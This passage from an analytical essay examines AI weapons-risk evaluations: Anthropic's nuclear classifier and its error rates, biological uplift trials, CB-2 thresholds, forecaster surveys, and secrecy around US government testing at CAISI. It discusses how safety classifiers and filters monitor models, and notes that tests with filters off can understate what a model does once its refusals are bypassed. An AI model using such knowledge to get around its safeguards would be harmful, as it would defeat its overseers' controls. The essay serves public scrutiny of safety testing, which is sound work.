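Anthropic's published test can't distinguish between the first three rows. The company would need to run about 30,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm to show with reasonable confidence that the false alarm rate was below 0.01%. Overall accuracy doesn't help, since a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate on this traffic.

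The classifier produced some false alarms once Anthropic began using it. When events in the Middle East had drawn attention to nuclear weapons, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second automated step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, had more context and correctly identified them as harmless. With such a step in place, a false alarm may use only a little extra computing time. It would be much more serious if Anthropic suspended accounts or contacted the authorities based on the first flag alone. The company has not disclosed the number of false alarms or the share that the second step corrects, so outsiders can't tell how well the two steps work together.

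Misses are harder to count than false alarms. Anthropic can review the conversations the classifier flags, but to count the misses in the example above, it would have to find five harmful conversations among nearly a million that the classifier had passed. A random sample of 10,000 would probably contain none of them. One way around this is to plant harmful prompts. Anthropic's own red-teamers did something similar by accident when they sent Claude deliberately worrying questions without knowing the classifier was running, and the classifier flagged them. This is better evidence than the artificial test because nobody had written the questions with the classifier in mind, but Anthropic didn't report how many questions there were or whether the classifier missed any.

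### Is the classifier worth having?

Anthropic argues mainly from precaution. Models are getting more capable, the same physics serves reactors and bombs, and a private company can't judge the danger alone because so much of the relevant knowledge is secret. On this view, it makes sense to build a safeguard before anyone has shown that a model can help with a nuclear weapon. Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, likewise told Axios in 2024 that testing what AI could generate about nuclear and radiological risks was a "national security imperative".

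Heidy Khlaaf has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. She calls the promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon a magic trick and "security theater". As the AI Now Institute summarises her argument, a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier is moot. She told WIRED in 2025 that if a model without the relevant data reveals nothing dangerous in testing, that doesn't show that the testers asked the right questions.

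Khlaaf is right that a clean result from such a model would prove little about how thorough the test was. It would also be weak evidence about later models, which may know more or be better at combining facts. Outsiders don't know whether the result was clean, since nobody has published it.

Her claim that the classifier is moot is weaker, because a model might not need secrets to give dangerous help. In the Nth Country Experiment, run by the weapons laboratory at Livermore in the 1960s, a few young physicists with no weapons experience used unclassified literature to produce a credible design for a nuclear explosive within about three years. A model that could do the same work faster would be a concern even if its training data contained no secrets. A classifier can also identify someone seeking a weapon, whether or not Claude can help them.

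The Livermore result only partly supports Anthropic, however. If trained physicists could design a bomb from library sources sixty years ago, design may not be what stops most groups from building one. They also need weapons-grade material, which is very hard to make or steal. Anthropic would have to explain which part of the process it thinks Claude could make easier.

Oliver Stephenson, an AI specialist at the Federation of American Scientists, told WIRED that Anthropic's concern was worth taking seriously, partly because nobody knows what models will be able to do in five years, but that he wanted the company to describe the risk in more detail. He also warned that secrecy requires the public to put a lot of trust in the people who decide what goes into such classifiers.

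His request matters because the relevant test depends on the attacker. A government with its own physicists already knows the textbook physics, so to be useful a model would have to help with difficult and probably secret engineering problems. A small group might benefit from much simpler explanations, but would still lack the nuclear material. A test designed for one attacker could miss what the other needs.

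Anthropic has already published a framework it could use for such an explanation. Its *Risk Report* (2026), issued in February, covers four priority categories of catastrophic risk, two of them about chemical and biological weapons and none about nuclear weapons. The company chooses priorities by asking how likely and how damaging a threat is, whether AI clearly adds to the danger from other technologies, and whether the scenario is plausible in light of history. It could answer those questions for nuclear weapons in a few pages, and readers would learn whether it left them off the list because it thinks AI adds little to the danger, because it relies on NNSA to assess that danger, or for some other reason.

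### Which answers need classified facts

Secrecy doesn't stand in the way of most of these questions.

| Question | What Anthropic or NNSA would need to disclose |
| --- | --- |
| Did NNSA's questions cover the important steps? (Khlaaf) | Classified facts, or the judgment of someone cleared to see them |
| Did Claude reveal anything both correct and secret? | Classified facts |
| Did Claude's training data contain secrets? (Khlaaf) | A public description of the data, and a cleared reader to recognise any secrets in it |
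| Could a model without secrets still help? (Khlaaf) | Mostly an unclassified risk model |
| Who is the attacker, and where would AI help? (Stephenson) | An unclassified risk model |
| Who decides what the classifier looks for? (Stephenson) | An unclassified account of the process, though not the list itself |
| How many test prompts were harmless, and were they fresh? | Ordinary test statistics |
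| How often does the classifier raise a false alarm on real traffic? | Ordinary test statistics |

The categories can overlap, as with the question about training data. Anthropic says it trained Claude Opus 4.5 on public internet text, non-public data from third parties, material from contractors and consenting users, and data it generated itself. Nothing in that list suggests access to government secrets. But a public web page can contain restricted information that someone leaked or worked out independently. Only a person who knew the secret could recognise it, and she couldn't point it out to Anthropic without confirming it.

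Outsiders would have to rely on someone with a clearance to answer the first two questions. NNSA could state how many specialists took part, how many hours they spent, whether their questions covered every major stage of weapons development, and whether Claude gave serious help at any stage. A cleared scientist from outside the agency could be more convincing, since NNSA both chose the indicators and checked the classifier's results. Arms-control researchers have worked on the similar problem of confirming that a warhead is genuine without revealing its design.

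The statistics would be the easiest to provide. Anthropic could publish the exact counts from its test, state whether it had kept the final prompts separate, and give the share of flagged conversations that turned out to be harmless. It could probably also release most of the harmless prompts, except those that would show an attacker the boundary between what the classifier allows and what it flags. Outsiders could then judge whether the classifier flags harmless questions from ordinary students and engineers.

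The risk model would take more thought, but it would show how much the classified answers matter. A secret finding about Claude's grasp of advanced weapon design would change little if Anthropic is mainly worried about a small group with no weapons-grade material. If Anthropic is worried about a government that already has the material, the finding may be the most important result of the tests, and the public will need somebody it trusts to read it.

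## Whether fuller disclosure would settle the biological disputes

If developers opened the records of their biological tests to critics, that would end some arguments about what a model can do, but not all of them. Two experts who disagree about a model may be disagreeing about:

- the facts in the withheld file, such as what the testers asked and how they marked the answers
- whether the test stands for real work, since someone who can write a good plan may be unable to carry it out
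- the threat model, especially whether the likely attacker is a novice, a trained biologist or a government
- how much proof anyone should need before restricting a model

Fuller disclosure would answer questions about what the undisclosed material contains, but may do little to settle other disputes. Two trials from 2025 help show how much disclosure can settle. Anthropic kept the marking scheme for one secret, while the researchers who ran the other published their methods and results in detail.

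### Anthropic's planning trial

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic tested whether the model helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a complete plan. The control group could use only basic internet resources, while the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Two outside firms, SepalAI and Mercor, supplied the participants. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric, which Anthropic has not published.

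| Group | Average score | Multiple of the control score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Every participant also made critical errors. Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that an uplift of at least five times, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's result was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out serious help to people with basic technical training, and it released the model with stronger safeguards.

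The trial was only part of the evidence for that decision, and the other results were mixed. On one long virology task, Opus 4 scored 0.83, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as a sign of dangerous capability. On the 33 private weapons questions, it beat the experts on 17, well below the warning threshold of 27 and one fewer than an older Claude model. Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, called the release the first real test of a 2023 policy in which Anthropic pledged to hold back certain models until it had adequate safety measures. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic, out of seven developers, with a human uplift trial of this kind.

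Epoch AI noticed that five times the control group's 25% score is 125%, so no model could have reached the fivefold threshold if the highest possible score was 100%. The "raw uplift" criterion would have required 105% if it means the difference between two groups' scores, or 80%, only 3.2 times the control score, if it means the score itself. The rubric may allow scores above 100%, or Anthropic may have chosen the multiple before it knew the control group's score. Anthropic could explain this in a sentence or two without helping an attacker.

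The trial's small size is a more serious problem. Opus 4 would have reached the 2.8 line if the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, and an average of 8 to 10 people can easily be off by that much. If the published margins describe the spread of individual scores, the true multiple could plausibly be from about 1.8 to 3.6. Testing more people would narrow that range, but publishing the rubric wouldn't.

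A reviewer who saw the rubric and the plans could still learn which steps the participants got wrong. A plan that scored 63% might be sound except for one gap, which the participant could have closed by asking Claude another question. It might also earn marks for many easy steps and be hopeless on the hardest one. The participants' critical errors matter much more in the second case, and a reviewer can't tell from the published scores which case applies.

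But Anthropic already had all this material, and it was still unsure what the trial meant. It called written planning a much weaker proxy for real attempts, which also require materials, persistence and practical skill. It said it did not know how uplift in a test translates to the real world, or how much hands-on skill matters compared with theory. Its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model. Anthropic also shared its complete assessment with its outside testing partners. A critic who received the same assessment would know much more about the trial, but would probably have the same doubts about what it shows about real attempts.

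### The Active Site laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the Active Site trial whose notebooks SecureBio and RAND researchers later reanalysed. The trial tested practical work directly, giving 153 novices the use of a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to a group with internet access only. The models ran without safety classifiers.

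Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main question was how many participants would complete three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind not known to cause disease. Together, these tasks resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

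| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

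Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the main result is very uncertain. It is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

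The researchers also pooled the three core tasks with two others, measuring small volumes of liquid and measuring genetic material. They did this after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. Their statistical model gave about an 86% chance that AI helps with a typical task of this kind, though the estimated benefit was modest. People with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

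### Two readings of one paper

Much in the paper supports a sceptic's view. The companies' models already did very well on written biology tests, yet novices who used them were no more likely to finish the core tasks than novices without them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials.

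Someone more worried about the models can point out that a small trial with few successes would probably have missed even a substantial effect. The AI group was ahead at nearly every step, and all the models are now well over a year old. She could also point out that more than half of the internet group grew cells without a mentor. Specialists had expected that task to be hard for beginners because people usually learn sterile technique and how to recognise healthy cells from a mentor.

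Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between written tests and laboratory results, and think both may be partly right. Written tests may overstate how useful a model is to someone who can't recognise a bad answer. Participants may also have got less help from the models than they could have, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. However, those who used AI more heavily were no more successful at growing cells.

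The pooled estimate can also be read as either reassuring or worrying. It probably rules out more than a 2.6-fold improvement on a typical task, but making a weapon takes many steps, and small advantages can multiply. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of five independent steps, it would multiply the chance of completing all five by almost six. The trial gives no sign that this happened, because the same statistical model estimated only a 1.32-fold improvement for the three core tasks together. However, that estimate could be far too high or far too low, and nobody asked the participants to combine the tasks into a single project.

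The trial's conditions differed from those of a real attempt in ways that could bias the result in either direction. Participants had a stocked laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build without attracting attention. But they had only eight weeks, while an attacker might have years and a stronger motive.

Both sides can read the same tables, so none of this disagreement comes from a secret result. More access did help with one narrower question, because the reanalysis traced some of the failures to bad advice from the models. But notebooks from 2025 can't show whether a model from late 2026 would give the same bad advice.

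### Novices, scientists and states

Both trials studied amateurs or people with only basic training. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, adds that state-backed research groups were among the users. Such people may already have laboratories and know how to grow cells, so an experiment on novices reveals little about how much Claude could help them.

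There is less public evidence about trained users. In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, Esvelt (2025) asked graduate-trained biologists to predict the consequences of a new and potentially catastrophic biological threat shortly before a report on it came out. The ten who used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet were not significantly more accurate than those who used web search. The study was very small and the model is now old, but the method avoids much of the usual secrecy. Because Esvelt knew the report would soon be public anyway, he could test people on a real threat and then describe the test openly.

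Anthropic now has separate thresholds for meaningful help with a known weapon (CB-1) and for the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one (CB-2), and it applied both to Mythos 5.1.

ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of companies' policies, records a change in the definition of CB-2. The older version focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The newer version requires the model to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but a critic could reasonably call it a higher threshold, because a model might save an expert team a great deal of time without being able to replace its best member.

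In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but the model's system card, transcribed online as *Claude Fable 5*, also says that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Someone concerned mainly about such actors could agree with Anthropic on every test result and still think that Mythos 5 had already crossed the line that matters.

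### The CB-2 judgements of 2026

Anthropic has reached the same conclusion about each of its leading models since then.

| Model | Date in 2026 | CB-1 | CB-2 | What Anthropic said about the CB-2 judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | Yes | No | "Much less clear" than for earlier models |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Yes | No | – |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Yes | No | Held "with some uncertainty" |
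| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Yes | No | Only modestly different from Mythos 5.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Yes | No | Still poor at judging novelty and what matters |

Anthropic assessed Opus 5.5 partly by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, so the company kept it below CB-2 as well and gave it the same expanded biological safeguards as its Fable models. This is sensible if the judgement on Mythos 5.1 was right, but any mistake in that judgement carries over to every later model that Anthropic compares with Mythos 5.1.

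In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 to write research reports. One scenario concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the work without Mythos 5.2; the equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Of the 32 participants, 27 said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no report so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overrated small variations on existing work.

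Which of these numbers matters most depends on what holds back people who want to develop new weapons. A tool that does 15 days' work in 16 hours is alarming if they lack skilled labour. If they lack good judgement, the low feasibility scores matter more, and the tool may just help them produce bad ideas faster. Anthropic takes the second view. Its published results are enough to show what the disagreement is about, but not to resolve it.

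Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these system cards in detail, agreed that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2, but wanted to know what number would have put it above that threshold. He also doubted that this kind of testing would reveal a step change in advance. Each model is a little better than the last, and each time the improvement looks too small to matter. He expects somebody will eventually find a way around the models' characteristic failures.

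His worry is plausible because better help with the easy steps of a project adds little danger while the hardest step still blocks the project. If that step is judging which ideas would work, a later model or a user with good judgement could make much faster progress than the earlier trend suggested. Anthropic had a similar concern in 2025, when it declined to rely on a test of creative biology to clear Opus 4, partly because scores could change gradually even as the model crossed an important threshold.

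Access to the unpublished reports would help resolve part of the biological disputes. Reviewers could check whether the feasibility scores were fair and whether a competent biologist would quickly catch the model's mistakes. They could also see how much depended on a few people's opinions. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* warned that the expert evaluations behind the previous judgement may have involved fewer than ten specialists. But reviewers could not learn from the reports what would happen if a more skilful user had a better model.

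### How much proof to require

In 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed a threshold. In 2026 it has repeatedly judged that models fall short of CB-2 while admitting to some uncertainty. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that a single final threshold encourages this, because any missing capability becomes a reason to say that the model hasn't crossed it. With intermediate levels, partial evidence would count in favour of stronger precautions, and the developer would have to justify not taking them. (The practical difference may be smaller than the labels suggest, since Anthropic extended some safeguards for Mythos 5.1 anyway.)

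People can agree about the evidence and still disagree about what to do. Suppose two officials both think there is a 10% chance that a model would give serious help to bioterrorists. One believes that missing a real danger would be 50 times as bad as imposing unnecessary safeguards, so she favours safeguards whenever the chance is above about 2%. Her colleague thinks it would be only four times as bad, so he favours them only when the chance is above 20%. Showing them the test questions would end their disagreement only if it moved their shared estimate below about 2% or above 20%.

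Unnecessary safeguards do hinder legitimate work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The company evidently decided that most of the earlier blocks were not worth the trouble they caused. With Mythos 5.2, organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for the less restricted version, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Strong safeguards therefore hinder approved researchers less, so less proof is needed to justify applying them to everyone else.

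### Forecasters who saw the same results

If experts disagreed mainly because they had seen different evidence, showing them the same evidence should reduce their disagreement. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues for the Forecasting Research Institute, comes closest to testing this. They asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the results of the Active Site trial before those results were known.

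| Median forecast of people completing the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the least accurate, although the groups were small and the ranking is only suggestive. A virologist chosen as a reviewer may be qualified to check an answer key but may not be able to predict what a novice will manage in a laboratory.

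The forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best agreed only slightly more, with the middle half of their answers running from 0.01% to 0.725%, a range of more than 70-fold. Their expectations of the trial were similar and fairly accurate, so most of their disagreement about the outbreak must have come from other questions, such as how many people want to cause one and what else would stop them.

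Three months later Parry and colleagues gave the forecasters the actual results and surveyed them again, and 65 of the 77 replied. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of answers narrowed notably. This is the best evidence that sharing results reduces disagreement about biological risk. But the forecasters had also seen each other's estimates, so some may have moved towards the group without learning anything new about biology. A cleaner study would show the trial results to a random half of the forecasters and only the other forecasts to the rest.

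The surveys were more successful at getting people to say what would change their minds. Parry and colleagues asked what the forecasters would think if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and only 5% without it. Their median estimate of outbreak risk rose to 0.7%. Anthropic also used fivefold uplift as its threshold for danger in the planning trial, but these forecasters thought even a fivefold gain in lab work would only about double the risk.

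In a separate survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the yearly risk of such an epidemic. The median rose to 1.5% when they assumed that models had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. According to *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a summary of the same study, it fell back close to 0.3% when they also assumed safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of DNA orders. An argument about a model's virology score may therefore matter less to the overall danger than whether sellers of synthetic DNA check their customers' orders.

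### Experiments that would settle more

Anthropic could resolve several disputes about the Opus 4 trial from its existing files. It could state the highest possible score, define "raw uplift" and publish the individual scores. A reviewer with confidential access could report how the rubric treated critical errors and whether participants could easily have fixed them. The same reviewer could check the feasibility scores for Mythos 5.2.

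No file shows whether a plan that scores 63% is more likely to work than one that scores 25%. Researchers could find out with a harmless organism. One group would write plans with and without AI, and specialists would grade them as Deloitte did. A second group would try to follow the plans in a laboratory without knowing the grades or which writers had used AI. If the highly graded plans succeeded more often, written trials would deserve more weight. If they didn't, developers would have a reason to stop relying on written trials.

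The Active Site trial needs repeating with current models and many more people. If 6.6% of the internet group succeed again, researchers would need more than 250 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of that rate in the AI group. They could use smaller groups if they gave people more time, because more would finish. Parry and colleagues found that forecasters expected only 7% of an AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030, so a much higher figure would surprise most of them. A separate trial with trained biologists would be more relevant to the scientists Anthropic blocked in September.

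Even very good experiments would not settle how much risk is acceptable. But if Anthropic named in advance the feasibility score that would put its next model at CB-2, say 6 out of 10, critics could argue that the threshold is too high or too low without seeing any of the reports.

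## Whether government testers can check on the public's behalf

Even if Anthropic named a score in advance, someone outside the company would have to check whether the next model had reached it. Government testers could do this for every developer, and they have advantages over private reviewers. They can hold security clearances, so they can read nuclear evidence that Anthropic's staff can't. They can consult weapons scientists, as well as intelligence officers who know which groups are trying to obtain weapons. They also have secure buildings and don't sell AI models.

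Governments have other interests, though. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that in June President Trump told national security agencies to work with industry to get the most advanced models to their staff. His administration also wants American developers to stay ahead of Chinese ones, and it has fought publicly with Anthropic. Officials may therefore feel pressure to keep quiet about a serious danger in an American model, or to exaggerate one if their superiors dislike the developer.

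### What the testers receive

The main American testing unit is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the standards agency within the Commerce Department. When NIST announced the May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, and experts from other agencies can join the testing.

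NIST announced that the new agreements "support testing in classified environments", but it didn't specify which subjects those tests would cover or what the companies would learn from them. It also didn't promise to publish any results. CAISI's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major models before and after release, but according to the Congressional Research Service they did not provide for public transparency about the testing. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the new agreements that same month, without explanation.

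A model tested "without safeguards" may still have some, because many developers combine trained refusals with separate filters. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) measured the abilities of three American models with the filters off but the trained refusals still in place. SecureBio's "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, lacked the trained refusals. CAISI's scores could therefore understate what a model would do for someone who had found a way around its refusals. Readers can allow for this because CAISI described its set-up.

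### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to do two things:

- create a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model"
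- design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure

The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". NIST has only a consulting role, and the order doesn't mention CAISI.

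The order concerns hacking and computer security. It doesn't mention nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, so it doesn't newly require anyone to classify tests of whether a model can help make such weapons. The nuclear tests of Claude were secret long before June because of the Atomic Energy Act. A biological test might be classified for reasons other than the order.

The order also rules out using the framework to create a compulsory licence for new models. Critics doubt that participation is really voluntary, because the administration can pressure developers in other ways. Transformer reports that the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI had apparently tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but had little influence on the decision.

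### The instruction to stop publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. The instruction came amid concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The Journal expected CAISI to keep testing and to share its findings within the government.

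The reported pause went further than the order, which classified a process for measuring cyber capabilities but didn't require CAISI to stop publishing anything. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's involvement and accepted that advanced models pose security risks. But he argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI had used its reports to warn American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

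In August, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, asked the Commerce Department to explain why CAISI had been unable to publish. Khanna (2026) was particularly concerned that its recent reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. In its own AI plan, the administration had told the centre to study both subjects and to publish its findings "as appropriate". The GLM-5.2 assessment has no section on either.

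### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Within days, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand wrote to the White House asking how it assessed advanced models, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026).

The campaign group Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four government bodies on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the group wanted the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the scheme, and that it argued the executive branch was choosing, without any oversight from Congress, which companies could release products. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret'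 Frontier AI Review* quotes the group's description of the framework as a "secret de facto regulatory regime".

The government's first response, in mid-September, was 132 almost entirely blacked-out pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from them except that Kratsios and another senior official had taken part in the discussions. The group then narrowed its request to four categories of record. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides also reached an agreement in September, but that the administration still declined to produce the key documents.

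In a letter dated 30 October, the government refused to release any part of the 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

| Withheld records | Pages | Grounds the government gave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; confidential advice and presidential communications |
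| Draft of an executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | Confidential advice and presidential communications |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential commercial information |

The table follows a list that the government supplied with its letter. American lawyers call such a list a Vaughn index, after a 1973 court case, and agencies use it to describe each withheld record and give the legal ground for withholding it. AI developers rarely provide anything similar. The government's list shows that the names of the trusted partners are secret partly because they come from companies' customer lists, a commercial reason unrelated to how dangerous a model is. If a developer published such an index for its test records, critics would know which omissions they could challenge without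 asking anyone to release hazardous material.

The government also said it could not separate out and release any part of the 60 pages. That is hard to accept for the framework, since the executive order had already made its main features public. The seven pages may reveal what the NSA's test can detect, but they presumably also contain ordinary rules about how a company applies and how long a review takes. A judge could read the document in private and decide whether any of it can be released. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the question by 6 November.

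Protect Democracy asked for the rules of the review, not for test questions or results, so winning its suit would not reveal what any model can do. The rules would still be useful because they might show whether the government tells a developer why its model crossed the threshold and whether the developer can appeal.

### What CAISI has published since June

CAISI did not stop publishing altogether. Its assessment of GLM-5.2, an openly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is dated 8 July, a month after the reported instruction. The public version must have appeared on 17 July or later, because it gives the company's stock market value on that day. The assessment compares the model with American ones on general ability, hacking skill and safeguards.

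CAISI also tested models on sensitive biology questions, and GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail. This is relevant to misuse, but it shows little about whether the model could help someone make a weapon, because CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct. A model that gave long, confident but useless instructions would do as badly on this test as one that gave good instructions.

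CAISI was more open about its methods than many developers are. It published a prompt that Z.ai had recommended for mathematics tests and disclosed that scores were 5–10% lower without it. It also repeated two of Z.ai's tests to check that it had set up the model properly. It kept several benchmarks private but described what they measured.

On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot. The British and American testers found that Kimi K3 could sometimes break into a simulated company network without human help. It completed the whole 32-step attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The assessment came out a few days before the date by which Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, so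 defenders had some warning.

The two reports also show how publication lets outsiders spot discrepancies. GLM-5.2 scored about 21% on a public test of exploiting software flaws in the first report and 24% on the same test in the second. The joint assessment doesn't explain the difference, which may come from a harmless change in the set-up and doesn't alter the ranking. But if the two agencies had released only their conclusions, nobody outside them could have asked about it.

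NIST's list of the centre's publications includes a third assessment, of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which came out in August, and newer guidance on how to prepare for incidents during training and testing. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, therefore exaggerated when it reported on 8 November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". It is more accurate to say that every model the centre has assessed in public since June is Chinese.

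But that was already the usual pattern. The assessments CAISI published in September 2025 and May 2026 were of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The last public assessment on NIST's list that was mainly about an American model appears to be a joint one with Britain from late 2024, when the centre had a different name. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and the public has seen only a few. The June instruction may have stopped CAISI from publishing reports on American models, but it did not end a regular series of them.

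Some results for American models do appear in the reports on Chinese ones. The GLM-5.2 assessment gives Claude Mythos Preview a score of 57% on the same test of exploiting flaws, even though Anthropic had restricted access to the model because of its hacking ability. There are no equivalent figures for help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

### How matters stood in late 2026

The centre has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. In April the White House removed one director after four days in the job, and his successor resigned in July. In November the head of NIST was still running the centre as acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some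 critics feared that this would let political appointees tone down unwelcome findings, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and influence.

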